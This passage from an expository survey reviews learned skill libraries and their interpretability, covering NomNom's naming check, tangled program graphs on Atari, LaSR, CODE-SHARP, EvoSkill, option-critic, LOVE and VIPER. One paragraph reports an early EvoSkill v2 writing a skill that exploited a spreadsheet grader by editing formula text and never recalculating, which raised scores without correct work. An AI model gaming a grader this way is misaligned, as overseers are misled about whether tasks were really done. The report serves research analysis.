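A name can pass NomNom's test even if the function rebuilt from it doesn't always match DreamCoder's original, as "findLargestElement" shows. The rebuilt function starts with 0 as the largest value so far and replaces it with each larger value it finds in the list. For the list [−3, −1], it returns 0, whereas the original returns −1. For an empty list, it also returns 0, whereas the original fails with an error. NomNom accepted the name because the sorting example contained only positive numbers.

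Here the name was right and the rebuilt function was wrong. A wrong name would be worse for an inspector. If DreamCoder had learned the version that starts from 0, its records for the sorting example would be the same, so a model could well propose the same name, and the name could pass the check. An inspector who trusted the name would then wrongly expect the function to handle negative numbers.

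NomNom also checks the output of the whole program, which may not depend on the function being named. One of the programs in the student studies reverses a list. It includes a function that adds one to a number and takes the remainder after division by three, but the program applies this function to an empty list, so it never runs. Any valid replacement with the right input and output types would leave the result unchanged, so the check couldn't reject a wrong name. NomNom did find an accurate name, "addOneModThree", but neither the name nor the check would show that the function has no effect on the program.

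If a name passes, a language model has used it to write a function that can do the original's job on the supplied examples. This makes the name more credible but doesn't show that the two functions agree on other inputs. An inspector could learn more by running both on many new inputs. Running them on the list [−3, −1] would immediately reveal the difference, and the inspector could then read the code to see which function was at fault.

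Current language models would probably propose better names. LILO used Codex, plus gpt-3.5-turbo for its documentation, and NomNom used text-davinci-003. These are all old OpenAI models, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a model from 2026 would achieve. Better models wouldn't remove the rebuilding check's limitation, though, which comes from testing the functions on only a few inputs.

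### Do learned functions match human concepts?

Naming a function is easier if it corresponds to something people already have a word for. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) looked for such a correspondence in small patterns of red and white squares. They asked people to assume a very simple rule had produced a four-by-four board and guess the colour of a hidden square on it. Repeating this with many people and squares gave a collection of patterns that people find natural. Other participants then described the 500 most common patterns in enough detail for somebody to redraw them. Each pattern received 9 to 12 descriptions.

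DreamCoder wrote programs to draw the same patterns that participants had described, once with library learning and once without. Patterns that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder used a learned library. There was no significant correlation without the library, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). One learned function drew the same shape that a participant had called a "U shape".

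Kumar and colleagues found further support by training neural networks to uncover the red squares on hidden boards. Some networks also had to predict DreamCoder's internal representation of each board. When those representations came from the version with library learning, the networks did better on patterns people had produced than on machine-generated patterns with similar statistics. People show the same difference. Networks trained with representations from the version without library learning showed no significant difference between the two kinds of pattern.

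The results suggest that compression and human description capture some of the same structure. But two descriptions can be short for different reasons, so a correlation between their lengths doesn't show that they use the same concepts. The patterns also came from people's sense of what is simple, which should make a match more likely than for arbitrary code. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether people could recognise the functions in the library, and they didn't report how many functions had a counterpart in the written descriptions.

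People may also choose to store different things than DreamCoder and Stitch, which keep whatever best compresses the programs they already have. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people choose with future tasks in mind. Participants built patterns on a ten-by-ten grid from basic shapes and operations such as adding, subtracting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in later tasks.

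Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. In the first, every new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. In the second, patterns came in groups of four, and each group combined the same hidden part with another shape in four different ways. A participant who noticed this could save the hidden part and reuse it for the rest of the group. The researchers measured how well the saved helpers compressed the whole sequence of tasks, including those still to come.

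In the first experiment, people and a DreamCoder-style method both chose helpers nearly as good as the best ones available with hindsight. In the second, people still did, but the DreamCoder-style method did worse. Two systems based on GPT-5.2, one of which could see all the previous tasks and solutions, did worse than people in both experiments. These systems had to choose useful helpers, not name or explain existing ones, so their results can't be used to update the findings from LILO and NomNom.

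Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions partly by anticipating what they will need. The evidence is indirect because they designed the second sequence to reward anticipation and didn't model how people predict the next task. They also pooled the helpers that participants created most often, so the result describes what the group had in common, and an individual's library could be much worse.

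If the conclusion holds more widely, compression could produce functions that people wouldn't have chosen, even when it works as intended. In the simple case of the hexagon-only function, a person who expected other polygons might have kept the general version. Both versions are easy to name. Naming is harder when the fragment that saves the most symbols includes parts of two separate ideas, because an accurate name then has to describe the code's steps instead of a familiar concept.

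## Evolved libraries: from reusable subroutines to tangled program graphs

DreamCoder and Stitch store a function because it shortens programs that already work. In evolutionary systems, a reusable part usually appears through a random change and survives because the programs containing it score well. The basic method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random programs and scores each one on a task. It then replaces the worst programs with altered copies of the better ones. The alterations include mutation, which changes an instruction at random, and crossover, which exchanges pieces between two programs. After many generations, the population may contain programs that do the task well, but they were not selected for readability.

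### Two early kinds of reusable part

John Koza's automatically defined functions, developed in the early 1990s, give each program a main body and one or more function definitions, which evolve together. The main body can call each function any number of times. A person usually decides beforehand how many functions each program has and how many arguments each function takes, while evolution produces the code.

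Parity, a common test problem, shows why this helps. A program must report whether an odd number of switches are on, using only *and*, *or* and *nand* ("not both"). For two switches, the answer is `(and (or a b) (nand a b))`, which has seven symbols. Each input appears twice, so nesting the same pattern takes 31 symbols for four switches and 127 for eight. If the pattern is a function, evolution has to find it only once, and the definition and main body together take 14 symbols for four switches and 22 for eight.

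These functions belong to a single program. Another program in the same population may have a function with the same label, such as "ADF0", but completely different code, so an inspector can't assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

Module acquisition, introduced by Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack in the same period, puts the parts in a library that the whole population can use. A "compress" operation picks a fragment of a program at random, stores it as a module and leaves a call in its place. Mutation and crossover can no longer alter the fragment, which protects useful code from damage but also preserves any faults. If the program does well, its descendants inherit the call and the module spreads. The operation factors out code as Stitch does, but Stitch chooses fragments by counting the symbols each would save.

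### Tangled program graphs

In Kelly and Heywood's *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (2017), an ordinary mutation can add a call to an earlier part. The agents play Atari video games from the screen alone, which the system reduces to a grid of 1,344 numbers. A tangled program graph consists of many small programs, each with at most 96 instructions. Each program does arithmetic on a few of the screen numbers and returns one number, its bid. Each program also has an action, initially one of the joystick's 18 positions.

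Programs work in teams, which start with two to five members. On each frame, every program in the team calculates a bid, and the agent takes the action of the program with the highest bid. If the bids are 4.1 for "left", 2.7 for "fire" and −0.3 for "up", the agent moves left. A program's bid is in effect a rule about when its action is appropriate. Kelly and Heywood score only the team's play, so a program has no score of its own.

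In each generation, the system deletes the weaker half of the teams that no other team calls and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors. An alteration can add or remove a program, or change a program's instructions or action. A new action is equally likely to be a joystick position or another team. When a program whose action is another team wins the bidding, that team's programs bid on the same frame, and so on until the winning program's action is a joystick position. The called team has become a sub-policy. Unlike an option, it has no stopping rule, because the next frame starts again from the top of the graph.

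The graph grows as more teams start calling existing ones. A team stops changing once another team calls it, and several graphs can share it. Kelly and Heywood describe such teams as "cached blocks of code". This has much the same effect as Angeline and Pollack's compress operation, except that a team freezes because another team has started using it. The team can change again if every program that calls it later disappears. Researchers don't have to guess the number of levels in advance, as they did with an earlier version of the method that evolved a library of specialist teams first and then policies that reused them.

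### The Atari results

Kelly and Heywood tested the method on 20 games in which DQN, a deep-learning agent from 2015, had fallen short of human players. The graphs beat DQN in 15 games and the human level in seven of those. This selection of games favours any competitor to DQN, so the result is weak evidence about Atari games in general.

A follow-up, *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning* (2018), evolved agents on three games at a time, switching games at random every ten generations. The last three columns below describe the work the best three-game agent does per decision.

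| Game | DQN score | Best one-game agent | Best three-game agent | Teams visited | Instructions run | Share of screen read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 8,309 | 30,689 | 14,683 | 3 | 588 | 17% |
| Frostbite | 328 | 3,836 | 3,092 | 4 | 844 | 24% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 4,127 | 3,988 | 5 | 1,064 | 29% |
| Asteroids | 1,629 | 2,389 | 1,431 | 5 | 999 | 27% |
| Battle Zone | 26,300 | 40,933 | 23,700 | 6 | 1,211 | 31% |
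| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 4,484 | 4,364 | 6 | 1,244 | 32% |

One agent played the first three games and beat DQN in all of them. Another played the last three and scored a little below DQN in each, but by less than the spread of its own scores. DQN performs millions of weight calculations per decision, while these agents execute roughly a thousand simple instructions. Kelly's doctoral thesis reports single agents that play up to five games.

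High scores don't always mean skilful play. In Centipede, one agent from the first generation, before any learning, held the joystick up and right and fired on every frame. It scored 12,890, more than DQN or a professional games tester, who scored 11,963. Anyone who read the agent's actions would have spotted this strategy immediately, but they couldn't have inferred it from the score.

More recent work keeps the same structure for continuous-control tasks. In *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026), the bidding can end at a group of programs that each output a number for one part of the action. These groups learn behaviours, which the teams above them learn to combine.

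### Tracing a decision and removing a part

An inspector can trace one decision exactly. In Centipede, this involves following three rounds of bidding and 588 instructions, and noting which program won each round and by how much. The programs that ran read only 17% of the screen, so changing the other 83% could not alter that decision if the programs' registers (the slots that hold intermediate results) started with the same values. For a deep network that processes the entire screen, an inspector would usually need experiments to establish something similar.

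A strategy is much harder to trace. In Frostbite, the best agent jumps between icebergs for about 1,000 frames to build an igloo, then takes about 200 more to walk inside. It executes more than half a million instructions in the building phase alone. None of them refers to an igloo, so the inspector has to recognise the plan by watching the game.

The graph's structure helps somewhat with the next level up. The 2018 paper maps, for each game, which teams one three-game agent used at least once. The top team took part in every decision, seven teams were used in both Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and each of the others was used in a single game. Removing a team that no Centipede test visited would not have changed the results of those tests.

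However, the number of visits to a team doesn't measure its importance. A team might take part in thousands of decisions that another team would have made identically, and the team that steers the agent into the igloo might be essential even if it rarely acts. An inspector can measure a team's importance by disabling the programs that call it, letting the next-highest bid win and comparing the scores, though the result covers only the situations that arise in the test games.

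Even a frozen team can choose different actions on the same screen, depending on which teams the agent visited before it. The graph can contain loops, so the agent never visits a team twice in one decision. If the winning program calls a team the agent has already visited, the next-highest bidder wins instead. An inspector who tested the team alone could miss this variation.

### Code that has no effect

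Evolved programs tend to collect instructions that do nothing, often called introns. Selection depends on the score, which these instructions don't lower. They can even protect a program's offspring from harmful mutations. Suppose a good program has only five instructions, all of them working, and a mutation changes one at random. The mutation always changes working code, usually for the worse. If the program also has 15 inert instructions, three in four mutations leave its behaviour unchanged, so more of its offspring play as well as it did. Over many generations, selection can favour programs with inert code for this reason alone.

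The following program is an example from Kelly and Heywood's paper with one inert line, the second, added. R0 to R7 are registers.

```
R0 ← R0 − R3
R5 ← cos(R2)
R1 ← R0 ÷ R7
R1 ← log(R1)
if R0 < R1 then R0 ← −R0
return R0
```

A simplifier works backwards from the result. The last line needs R0, the line above it needs R0 and R1, and the two lines before that produce R1. Nothing needs R5, so the simplifier can delete the second line without changing the result on any input. Kelly and Heywood note that such code is easy to skip when running this style of program.

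This procedure misses other useless code. If R7 were always 1, the program would compare R0 with its logarithm. A positive number is always larger than its logarithm, so for positive values the sign would never flip, and the three lines that decide whether to flip it would do nothing. Working backwards keeps all three because the returned value formally depends on them. Showing that they do nothing takes mathematical reasoning or testing, and testing can't rule out an effect on untested inputs.

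A whole program can also be inert if its bid never wins. Kelly and Heywood's system doesn't remove programs for this reason. It requires each new or altered program's bids on 50 recent screens to differ from those of every other program. This limits exact duplicates but doesn't ensure that a program ever affects play.

Simplification thus produces a shorter program that behaves the same and takes less time to read. It can't reveal an intended purpose, because no programmer wrote the code with one in mind. The simplified example is five lines of easy arithmetic, and its only evident meaning is how much to bid for a particular action.

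### Language models as a source of changes

Language models can replace some of the random changes with informed ones, and they write code and text that are easier to read. But using them doesn't necessarily produce a library. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a system in which several language models revise whole codebases, guided by automatic evaluation. AlphaEvolve stores scored programs and shows some of them to the models as a starting point for new attempts.

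AlphaEvolve can therefore choose among its stored programs, as a skill library does. But it retrieves earlier attempts at the current problem, and programs for other problems don't call them, so it stores past solutions rather than skills. Alzubi and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaEvolve's results are too task-specific to yield reusable components. They are promoting a rival system, but their point follows from how AlphaEvolve uses its stored programs.

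LaSR, introduced in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a library. It does symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits a set of data, and extends PySR, which evolves formulas by random mutation and crossover. After each round, a language model compares the best and worst formulas and writes a plain-English "concept" describing what the good ones have in common. LaSR adds this concept to its library and prompts the model to derive further concepts from those already there. In a small share of later steps, as low as 1% in the main experiment, a language model prompted with a few of these concepts changes the formulas.

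LaSR found 72 of 100 physics equations and PySR found 59, although the paper's introduction gives LaSR's total as 66. The total of 72 combines four configurations run in sequence, each trying only the equations that the earlier ones had missed, so it may overstate what one configuration can do. Repeated attempts of this kind didn't improve PySR's total. On 41 invented equations that the language model couldn't have memorised, LaSR's formulas explained 91% of the variation in the test data, and PySR's explained 7%.

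The concepts are readable but often uninformative. While searching for the formula for a dipole's electric field, LaSR recorded that good expressions "exhibit a balance between mathematical operations", including multiplication and trigonometric functions. A reader couldn't predict a formula from that. LaSR also adds new concepts to its library without testing them, because Grayeli and colleagues found it hard to score them individually. They warn that even a concept that improves the search may do so because of quirks in the model or data, and may mislead a scientist who takes it as an explanation. The formula is safer, since anyone can check it against new data without relying on the concepts.

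LaSR therefore keeps a library of hints that it can sample for reuse but that can't be executed. The library starts over for each dataset unless the user supplies hints.

### CODE-SHARP: programs around a neural policy

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) keeps a library in the full sense, because its later skills call earlier ones. It trains an agent on skills that a language model generates from a game's source code. Each skill is a short Python program with a test for success and a list of prerequisites. For example, "craft a stone pickaxe" succeeds when the agent has one. If the agent lacks stone, the program passes control to "mine stone", which may pass it to "craft a wood pickaxe". The program repeats this check at every step, so the agent always works on the first prerequisite it is missing.

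In CODE-SHARP, a language model judges whether each proposed skill is correct, feasible and new. The system then trains a copy of the agent with the chosen candidates added, and keeps those whose success rate rises by at least five percentage points during the trial. It also rewrites existing skills, mostly weak ones, and replaces the old version if the new one succeeds more often. In long runs on an extended version of Craftax, a survival game, the library grew to about 90 skills. Rewriting raised the average success rate of the affected skills from 24.3% to 41.0%. For example, one program for killing an orc warrior sent the agent into the dungeon before it had made a sword, and the rewritten version had it make the sword first.

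On 22 standard achievements in the basic game, the median success rate was 94.8%, against 15.8% for the better of two earlier methods. When Bornemann and colleagues kept the same trained agent but replaced each skill program with one that lists every step and calls no other skills, the median fell to 38.9%. This drop doesn't measure the effect of reuse alone, because part of it came from losing the check at every step and part from mistakes the language model made in the longer lists.

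The programs specify two of an option's three parts: when a skill can start and when it has succeeded. The third part, the policy that picks the actions, is a single neural network shared by all the skills. An inspector can read that the agent needs stone before it can make the pickaxe, but not how it will look for stone or what it will destroy on the way.

There is more evidence that skill names are accurate in CODE-SHARP than in most libraries. Bornemann and colleagues tested each achievement by selecting the skill with the most similar name, so high success rates mean that the names usually matched the behaviour. However, the average rate was only 67.2%, and a failure could result from either a poor match or an unlearned skill. The network's input also includes the skill's name in numerical form, so correcting a misleading name might change what the agent does.

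A skill's name can be accurate and still leave out what the skill does for the skills that call it. One skill rewards the agent for placing a torch at the edge of a lit area. Its name doesn't mention exploration, but as a prerequisite for other skills, it makes the agent explore dark mines, because each torch moves the edge further out.

### EvoSkill: what a selection test lets through

EvoSkill applies evolutionary selection to skill files. One agent attempts a set of tasks, a second studies its failures and proposes a new skill or an edit to an existing one, and a third writes the skill file. EvoSkill then scores the agent with the changed files on validation questions that weren't used to write the skills. It keeps the few best-scoring sets of skills and starts each new round from one of them. The skills form a true library, since the agent chooses and loads them individually for new tasks.

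Alzubi and colleagues say that EvoSkill keeps only skills that improve the validation score, but their algorithm lets any candidate into the group it retains while there is room, even if the candidate scores worse than the set it came from. Once the group is full, a candidate only has to beat the group's weakest member.

Skills merged from separate runs raised accuracy on questions about US Treasury documents from 60.6% to 67.9% (68.1% in the paper's table), while the best single run reached 65.8%. A skill for persistent web searching, reused unchanged on a different set of search questions, raised accuracy from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers out of 128. Each Treasury configuration had only one run, and the validation set contained 17 questions, so one lucky answer could raise the validation score by nearly six percentage points.

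EvoSkill leaves an inspector a good record. It saves each set of skills as a separate branch in version control, so anyone can see what changed between a set and its parent. It also logs every proposal with its score, including the rejected ones.

In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) drop the selection test because of this kind of noise. They tested two rival systems that reject candidates and found that every rejection was decided by two tasks or fewer, although more than two tasks changed between pass and fail when the same agent repeated them. The new version accepts every set of skills and relies on a single long-running agent to notice and undo bad edits. On spreadsheet tasks, agents using its skills passed 126 of 312 attempts, compared with 102 using the better rival's skills and 81 using none. When the systems received only pass-or-fail results from training attempts, the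 figures were 105 for EvoSkill v2 and 107 for that rival. The systems differ in several other ways, so these results don't show that dropping the test helped.

Other developers still test skills before accepting them. *EvoTER* (2026), a system for embodied agents, lets the component that writes skills consult privileged information from a simulator, then retests each candidate with only the agent's ordinary tools. If the candidate fails, the library doesn't change.

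More repetitions would reduce the noise in a selection test but wouldn't help if the scoring were wrong. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found such a fault in the spreadsheet benchmark, whose grader read the value saved beside each formula without recalculating it. The system wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the text of a formula and never to recalculate, which raised the score without making the spreadsheets right. Huang and colleagues have since changed the grader to recalculate every formula. The skill was in plain English, and a reader who knew spreadsheets would have had good reason to question the instruction never to recalculate.

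## Neural sub-policies: learning options and turning policies into decision trees

CODE-SHARP leaves only the choice of actions to a neural network. Other systems learn a whole option, including the rule for when it stops, as network weights, so an inspector has no text to read. The inspector can watch the option run, or copy its behaviour into a form that is easier to check, such as a decision tree.

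### Option-critic: options learned from reward

Many early methods for discovering options first looked for subgoals, such as a doorway between two rooms, and then trained a policy to reach each one. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that learns options from the task's reward alone. A person chooses the number of options, and the system learns a policy and a stopping rule for each one, as well as a high-level policy that chooses among them.

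The stopping rules depend on two estimates. Q(s, ω) is the reward the agent can expect from state s if it continues with option ω, and V(s) is the reward it can expect if it chooses an option afresh. If the agent enters state s while ω is running, and β(s) is the probability that ω stops there, its expected reward is

U(ω, s) = (1 − β(s)) Q(s, ω) + β(s) V(s)

Suppose a household robot enters the hall while its "open a door" option is running. Continuing is worth 8 points, and choosing an option again is worth 10. If the robot stops the current option with probability 0.3, its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 8.6 points. A probability of 0.4 would give 8.8, so training raises the stopping probability. If continuing were worth 12 points, training would lower it. The direction depends on the sign of Q − V, which *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes as the current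 option's advantage over switching to a new one.

Option-critic trains the policy inside each option by making an action more likely if it leads to more reward over the whole task. A subgoal method would reward the door option for opening the door, while option-critic rewards it for anything that raises the robot's total reward, which may include a movement that only helps the next option. An inspector therefore has no stated purpose to check the option against.

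Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in a grid of four connected rooms. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in one of the rooms, and option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although the researchers had not specified that doorways mattered. Agents with eight options outscored the original DQN in three of four Atari games.

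### Options that shrink or take over

In the Atari experiments, options tended to get shorter during training. The formula above shows why. If the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, V equals that value. Q − V is then zero for the best option and negative for every other, so training either raises a stopping probability or leaves it alone. Bacon and colleagues expected this, because single actions are enough in theory to solve any task of this kind. An option that stops after one step is hardly a skill, because the high-level policy still has to make a decision at every step.

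To remedy this, they added a margin of 0.01 to Q − V. If continuing is worth 9.995 and the best option is worth 10, the difference of −0.005 becomes +0.005, and training lowers the stopping probability. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes a similar remedy called a deliberation cost, which sets how much better a new option must be before it replaces the current one.

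Options can also fail in the opposite way, with one taking over the whole task. If a single option's network can solve the task alone, the others add nothing to the reward, so training for reward won't keep them distinct. Too large a margin would encourage this. With a margin of 3, the robot in the hall would learn to continue with the option worth 8 points even though another is worth 10. If the margin exceeded every difference between the options, whichever one started first would eventually run to the end. Somebody has to choose a margin between these extremes, and the reward doesn't determine which option length would be most useful later or easiest to understand.

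### LOVE: cutting recordings into skills

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, approached the problem through description length. Their system, LOVE, learns from recordings of an agent that already performs tasks well. Each recording lists states and actions, without rewards. LOVE trains several networks together:

1. A stopping rule decides at each step, from what has happened so far, whether a new segment begins.
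2. A second network looks at the whole recording and gives each segment a skill code from a fixed set.
3. A skill policy receives the code and the current state, and predicts the action in the recording.
4. A penalty on the expected length of the codes discourages unnecessary segments and unnecessary variety, provided that the predictions remain accurate enough.

After training, an agent needs only the stopping rule and the skill policy to run a skill. LOVE drops the codes it rarely used and adds the rest to the agent's ordinary actions when the agent learns a new task.

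Earlier methods omitted the penalty and maximised likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded actions. Likelihood alone doesn't determine how to divide a recording into skills. A separate skill for every action can reproduce the recording perfectly, and so can one skill that covers the whole recording. Both get the same likelihood as a useful division into errands, so training doesn't favour the errands.

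LOVE's penalty is the average number of segments per recording multiplied by the entropy of the skill codes, which is the average number of bits needed to name a code when common codes get short names. Suppose each recording shows a robot doing three errands in a row, each equally likely to be any of four possible errands. Each errand takes four actions, and the robot uses four kinds of action equally often.

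| One skill for each | Different skills | Segments per recording | Bits per segment | Bits per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 4 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Errand | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Whole recording | 64 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

LOVE's penalty rules out single-action skills. But it doesn't distinguish four reusable errand skills from 64 skills that each fit one combination of errands, because it counts the bits needed to name skills but not to store them. DreamCoder and Stitch count both. Jiang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the storage bits because a neural network's complexity is hard to measure. In practice, the fixed number of codes limits how many separate skills LOVE can learn.

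Using a single skill for all the recordings would take even fewer bits, since naming the only code takes none. The need for accurate predictions can prevent this. If the state doesn't show which errand comes next, one skill can't predict where the robot will turn when it finishes an errand. In LOVE's main experiment, the recordings left out the list of objects the agent had to collect, so a new code had to supply this information. If the state had revealed the plan, one skill could have reproduced every recording without using any bits to name codes.

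In *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) report this kind of collapse on harder tasks, where an agent trained with LOVE's penalty may still treat a whole recording as one skill. Their own system, LAST, gives the skill policy the goal as an input, which makes a single skill more capable. They switch off the compression penalty at the start of training, partly to stop LAST from settling on one skill too quickly.

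### What LOVE recovered

Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared LOVE with DDO and VTA, two methods that maximise likelihood alone, on 2,000 recordings of an agent collecting three objects in a ten-by-ten grid. The natural places to cut the recordings were the moments when the agent picked up an object. In the table, precision is the share of a method's cuts that fell at those moments, recall is the share of those moments that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

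| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DDO, minimum skill length | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA, minimum skill length | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

DDO and VTA cut at nearly all the right places because they cut after almost every action. Imposing a minimum skill length prevented single-action skills but did not correct where the cuts fell. LOVE also used a minimum length during training, so the fair comparison is with the third and fourth rows, where the difference is still very large.

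The agent then had to learn tasks with five objects, more than any recording contained. When the agent was rewarded only for completing the whole list, it scored high with LOVE's skills and zero with every other method. With three objects, however, DDO with a minimum length learned about as fast as LOVE, although its skills seemed to stop at random places on the way to an object. Fast learning is therefore weak evidence that a skill corresponds to something a person would recognise.

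The recordings also made the skills easier to recognise. A search program had produced them by finding short routes to the objects, so "go to an object and pick it up" was already the repeated unit, much like the scaled polygons in Stitch's drawing programs. The authors warn that LOVE might learn noisy or unhelpful behaviour from less tidy data. Even in a simple test with coloured video frames, it occasionally produced a code shorter than the theoretical minimum by reproducing the frames imperfectly. A very short description can therefore be a sign that the skills have lost part of the original behaviour.

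### When skills help at all

Some tasks have little repeated structure to extract. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, made this precise for tasks where actions have predictable effects and the agent gets a reward only at the goal. They measure the difficulty of learning from experience as

number of available actions × average length of the shortest solution

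If a robot has four actions and needs 12 steps on average, the difficulty is 4 × 12 = 48. Adding four skills that reduce the 12 steps to three decisions lowers the difficulty to 8 × 3 = 24. Adding 20 skills with the same effect raises it to 24 × 3 = 72, which is worse than having no skills, because the robot has to try out every skill as well as every action.

How much skills can save depends on a quantity that Li and colleagues call incompressibility. It is the largest value, over all ε between 0 and 1, of

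[H − log((1 − ε)/ε)] ÷ [d × log(|A|/(1 − ε))]

H is the entropy of the start states, d is the average length of the shortest solution and |A| is the number of actions. The terms with ε account for marking where a solution ends. Roughly, the formula compares the information needed to specify a start state with the space its solution takes when written out action by action. If no sequence of actions solves two different states, the result lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the written-out solutions are already about as short as any code could make them, so there is hardly any repetition to factor out.

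For skills that are fixed sequences of actions, Li and colleagues proved a limit on the improvement in such tasks. If A₀ is the original set of actions and A₊ is the set with skills added, then

new difficulty ÷ old difficulty ≥ (|A₊| log |A₀|) ÷ (|A₀| log |A₊|) × incompressibility

Their version of the 2×2×2 Rubik's cube has three actions and an incompressibility of 0.81. Adding one action sequence can therefore reduce the difficulty by at most about 15%, and adding three can reduce it by at most about 1%. Adding four raises the difficulty by at least 6%, whichever sequences are chosen. An automatic method for choosing how many sequences to add chose none for the cube.

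This limit applies to learning from experience the agent has already gathered. Skills can help more with exploration, where the agent has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything. Options are also more flexible than fixed sequences. Li and colleagues therefore tested LOVE's options directly by measuring how many training steps the agent needed with and without them. The ratios of these step counts are averages over five runs.

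| Task | Possible start states | Incompressibility | Steps with options ÷ steps without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | 1 | 0.00 | 0.000007 ± 0.000007 |
| CompILE, two objects | 59 | 0.15 | 0.00023 ± 0.00011 |
| 8-puzzle | 181,439 | 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.19 |
| Small Rubik's cube | 3,674,159 | 0.81 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

The gain falls as incompressibility rises, as the theory predicts, but there are only four tasks, and the difference between the two puzzles is smaller than the uncertainty. Li and colleagues also recorded a ratio of 1 whenever the options didn't help, so any harm from skills wouldn't appear in the table.

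CliffWalking shows why a large gain need not mean a useful library. The agent always starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach another without stepping off a cliff, so a single fixed sequence of actions solves the task, but that sequence would be useless on a different map. More generally, one skill that solves the task from every start state reduces the measure of difficulty to the number of original actions plus one. It also reduces to zero the version of incompressibility that, under mild approximations, corresponds to LOVE's objective. Both measures therefore strongly favour an option that takes over the whole task. Favouring several smaller, recognisable skills requires something else, such as a limit on what one skill can do.

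### What an inspector can see of a neural option

An inspector can see much of what an option does on a small grid. Bacon and colleagues mapped each option's stopping probability in every cell of the four rooms. Adding maps of the action probabilities would complete the description, because the options depended only on the current cell.

An Atari agent sees four consecutive screen images, and there are far too many possible combinations to map. The start set doesn't narrow them down, because Bacon and colleagues let every option start in any state. They call this perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. An inspector can only record where the high-level policy chose an option, what the option did and where it stopped.

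Such samples can still be informative. In the submarine game Seaquest, Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options and found them easy to interpret, because one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. They give no similar account of the eight-option agents whose scores they report.

Language models can supply labels, as in Fu and colleagues' LAST. GPT-4 is given the goal and action list of a recorded household task, and it divides the list into pieces of up to five actions, with a short description of each piece. In one example, it divided 44 actions into 13 pieces, with labels such as "Navigate to kitchen step 1". LAST then trains a model that can merge these pieces into longer skills but can't split them. On short household subtasks, the resulting agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 47% for LOVE.

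GPT-4's labels describe the initial segments, not the skills that LAST finally learns. Fu and colleagues named those skills by looking through segments that shared a skill code. Five skills appeared in all three training runs, including one they called "take from open receptacle". They also counted the actions in the segments and found that "move ahead" made up more than 70% of the actions in the skill for moving around a kitchen or bedroom.

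These names are reasonable summaries of the samples, but they aren't enough to establish what the skills do. GPT-4 didn't see the robot's images, so it might describe a failed attempt to pick something up as a success. Fu and colleagues warn that errors in GPT-4's labels could affect the skills, because LAST uses the labels during training. LAST's skill policy also receives the goal of the whole task, so the same skill code could produce different behaviour for "heat the potato" and "wash the potato", even if everything in view were identical.

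None of this evidence establishes how an option behaves in states that nobody has examined. The network produces an action for every possible input, but it is trained on only some of them. Two networks could agree on every recorded state, yet when the expected object is missing from a table, one might stop and the other might pick up the nearest knife. The stopping rule is also a network, so an unfamiliar state could make the option end too early or run too long.

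Further training can change the behaviour again. In option-critic's Atari agents, the options share every network layer except the last, so an update meant for one option can alter the others. Evidence about a neural option therefore applies to only one version of the whole network, unlike evidence about a frozen team in a tangled program graph.

### VIPER: copying a policy into a decision tree

Instead of inspecting a network, a developer can train something simpler to do its job. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which copies a neural policy into a decision tree. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state, such as whether the ball's height is above a certain number, and the answers lead to an action. VIPER builds it in a loop:

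1. The neural policy plays, and VIPER records the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. VIPER trains a decision tree on these examples.
3. The tree plays. For every state it reaches, VIPER records what the neural policy would have done there.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new tree. After repeating this many times, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The tree has to play the game during training because its mistakes lead to situations that the network may never reach. A network that plays Pong well may never let the ball get far from its paddle, so recordings of its games would contain no examples of how to recover.

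VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose many points. The weight is the value of the network's choice minus the value of the worst available action. If the ball is far away and the three possible moves are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.9 points, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the moves are worth 10, 4 and 3, the weight is 7, so VIPER is 70 times as likely to pick this example when it trains the tree.

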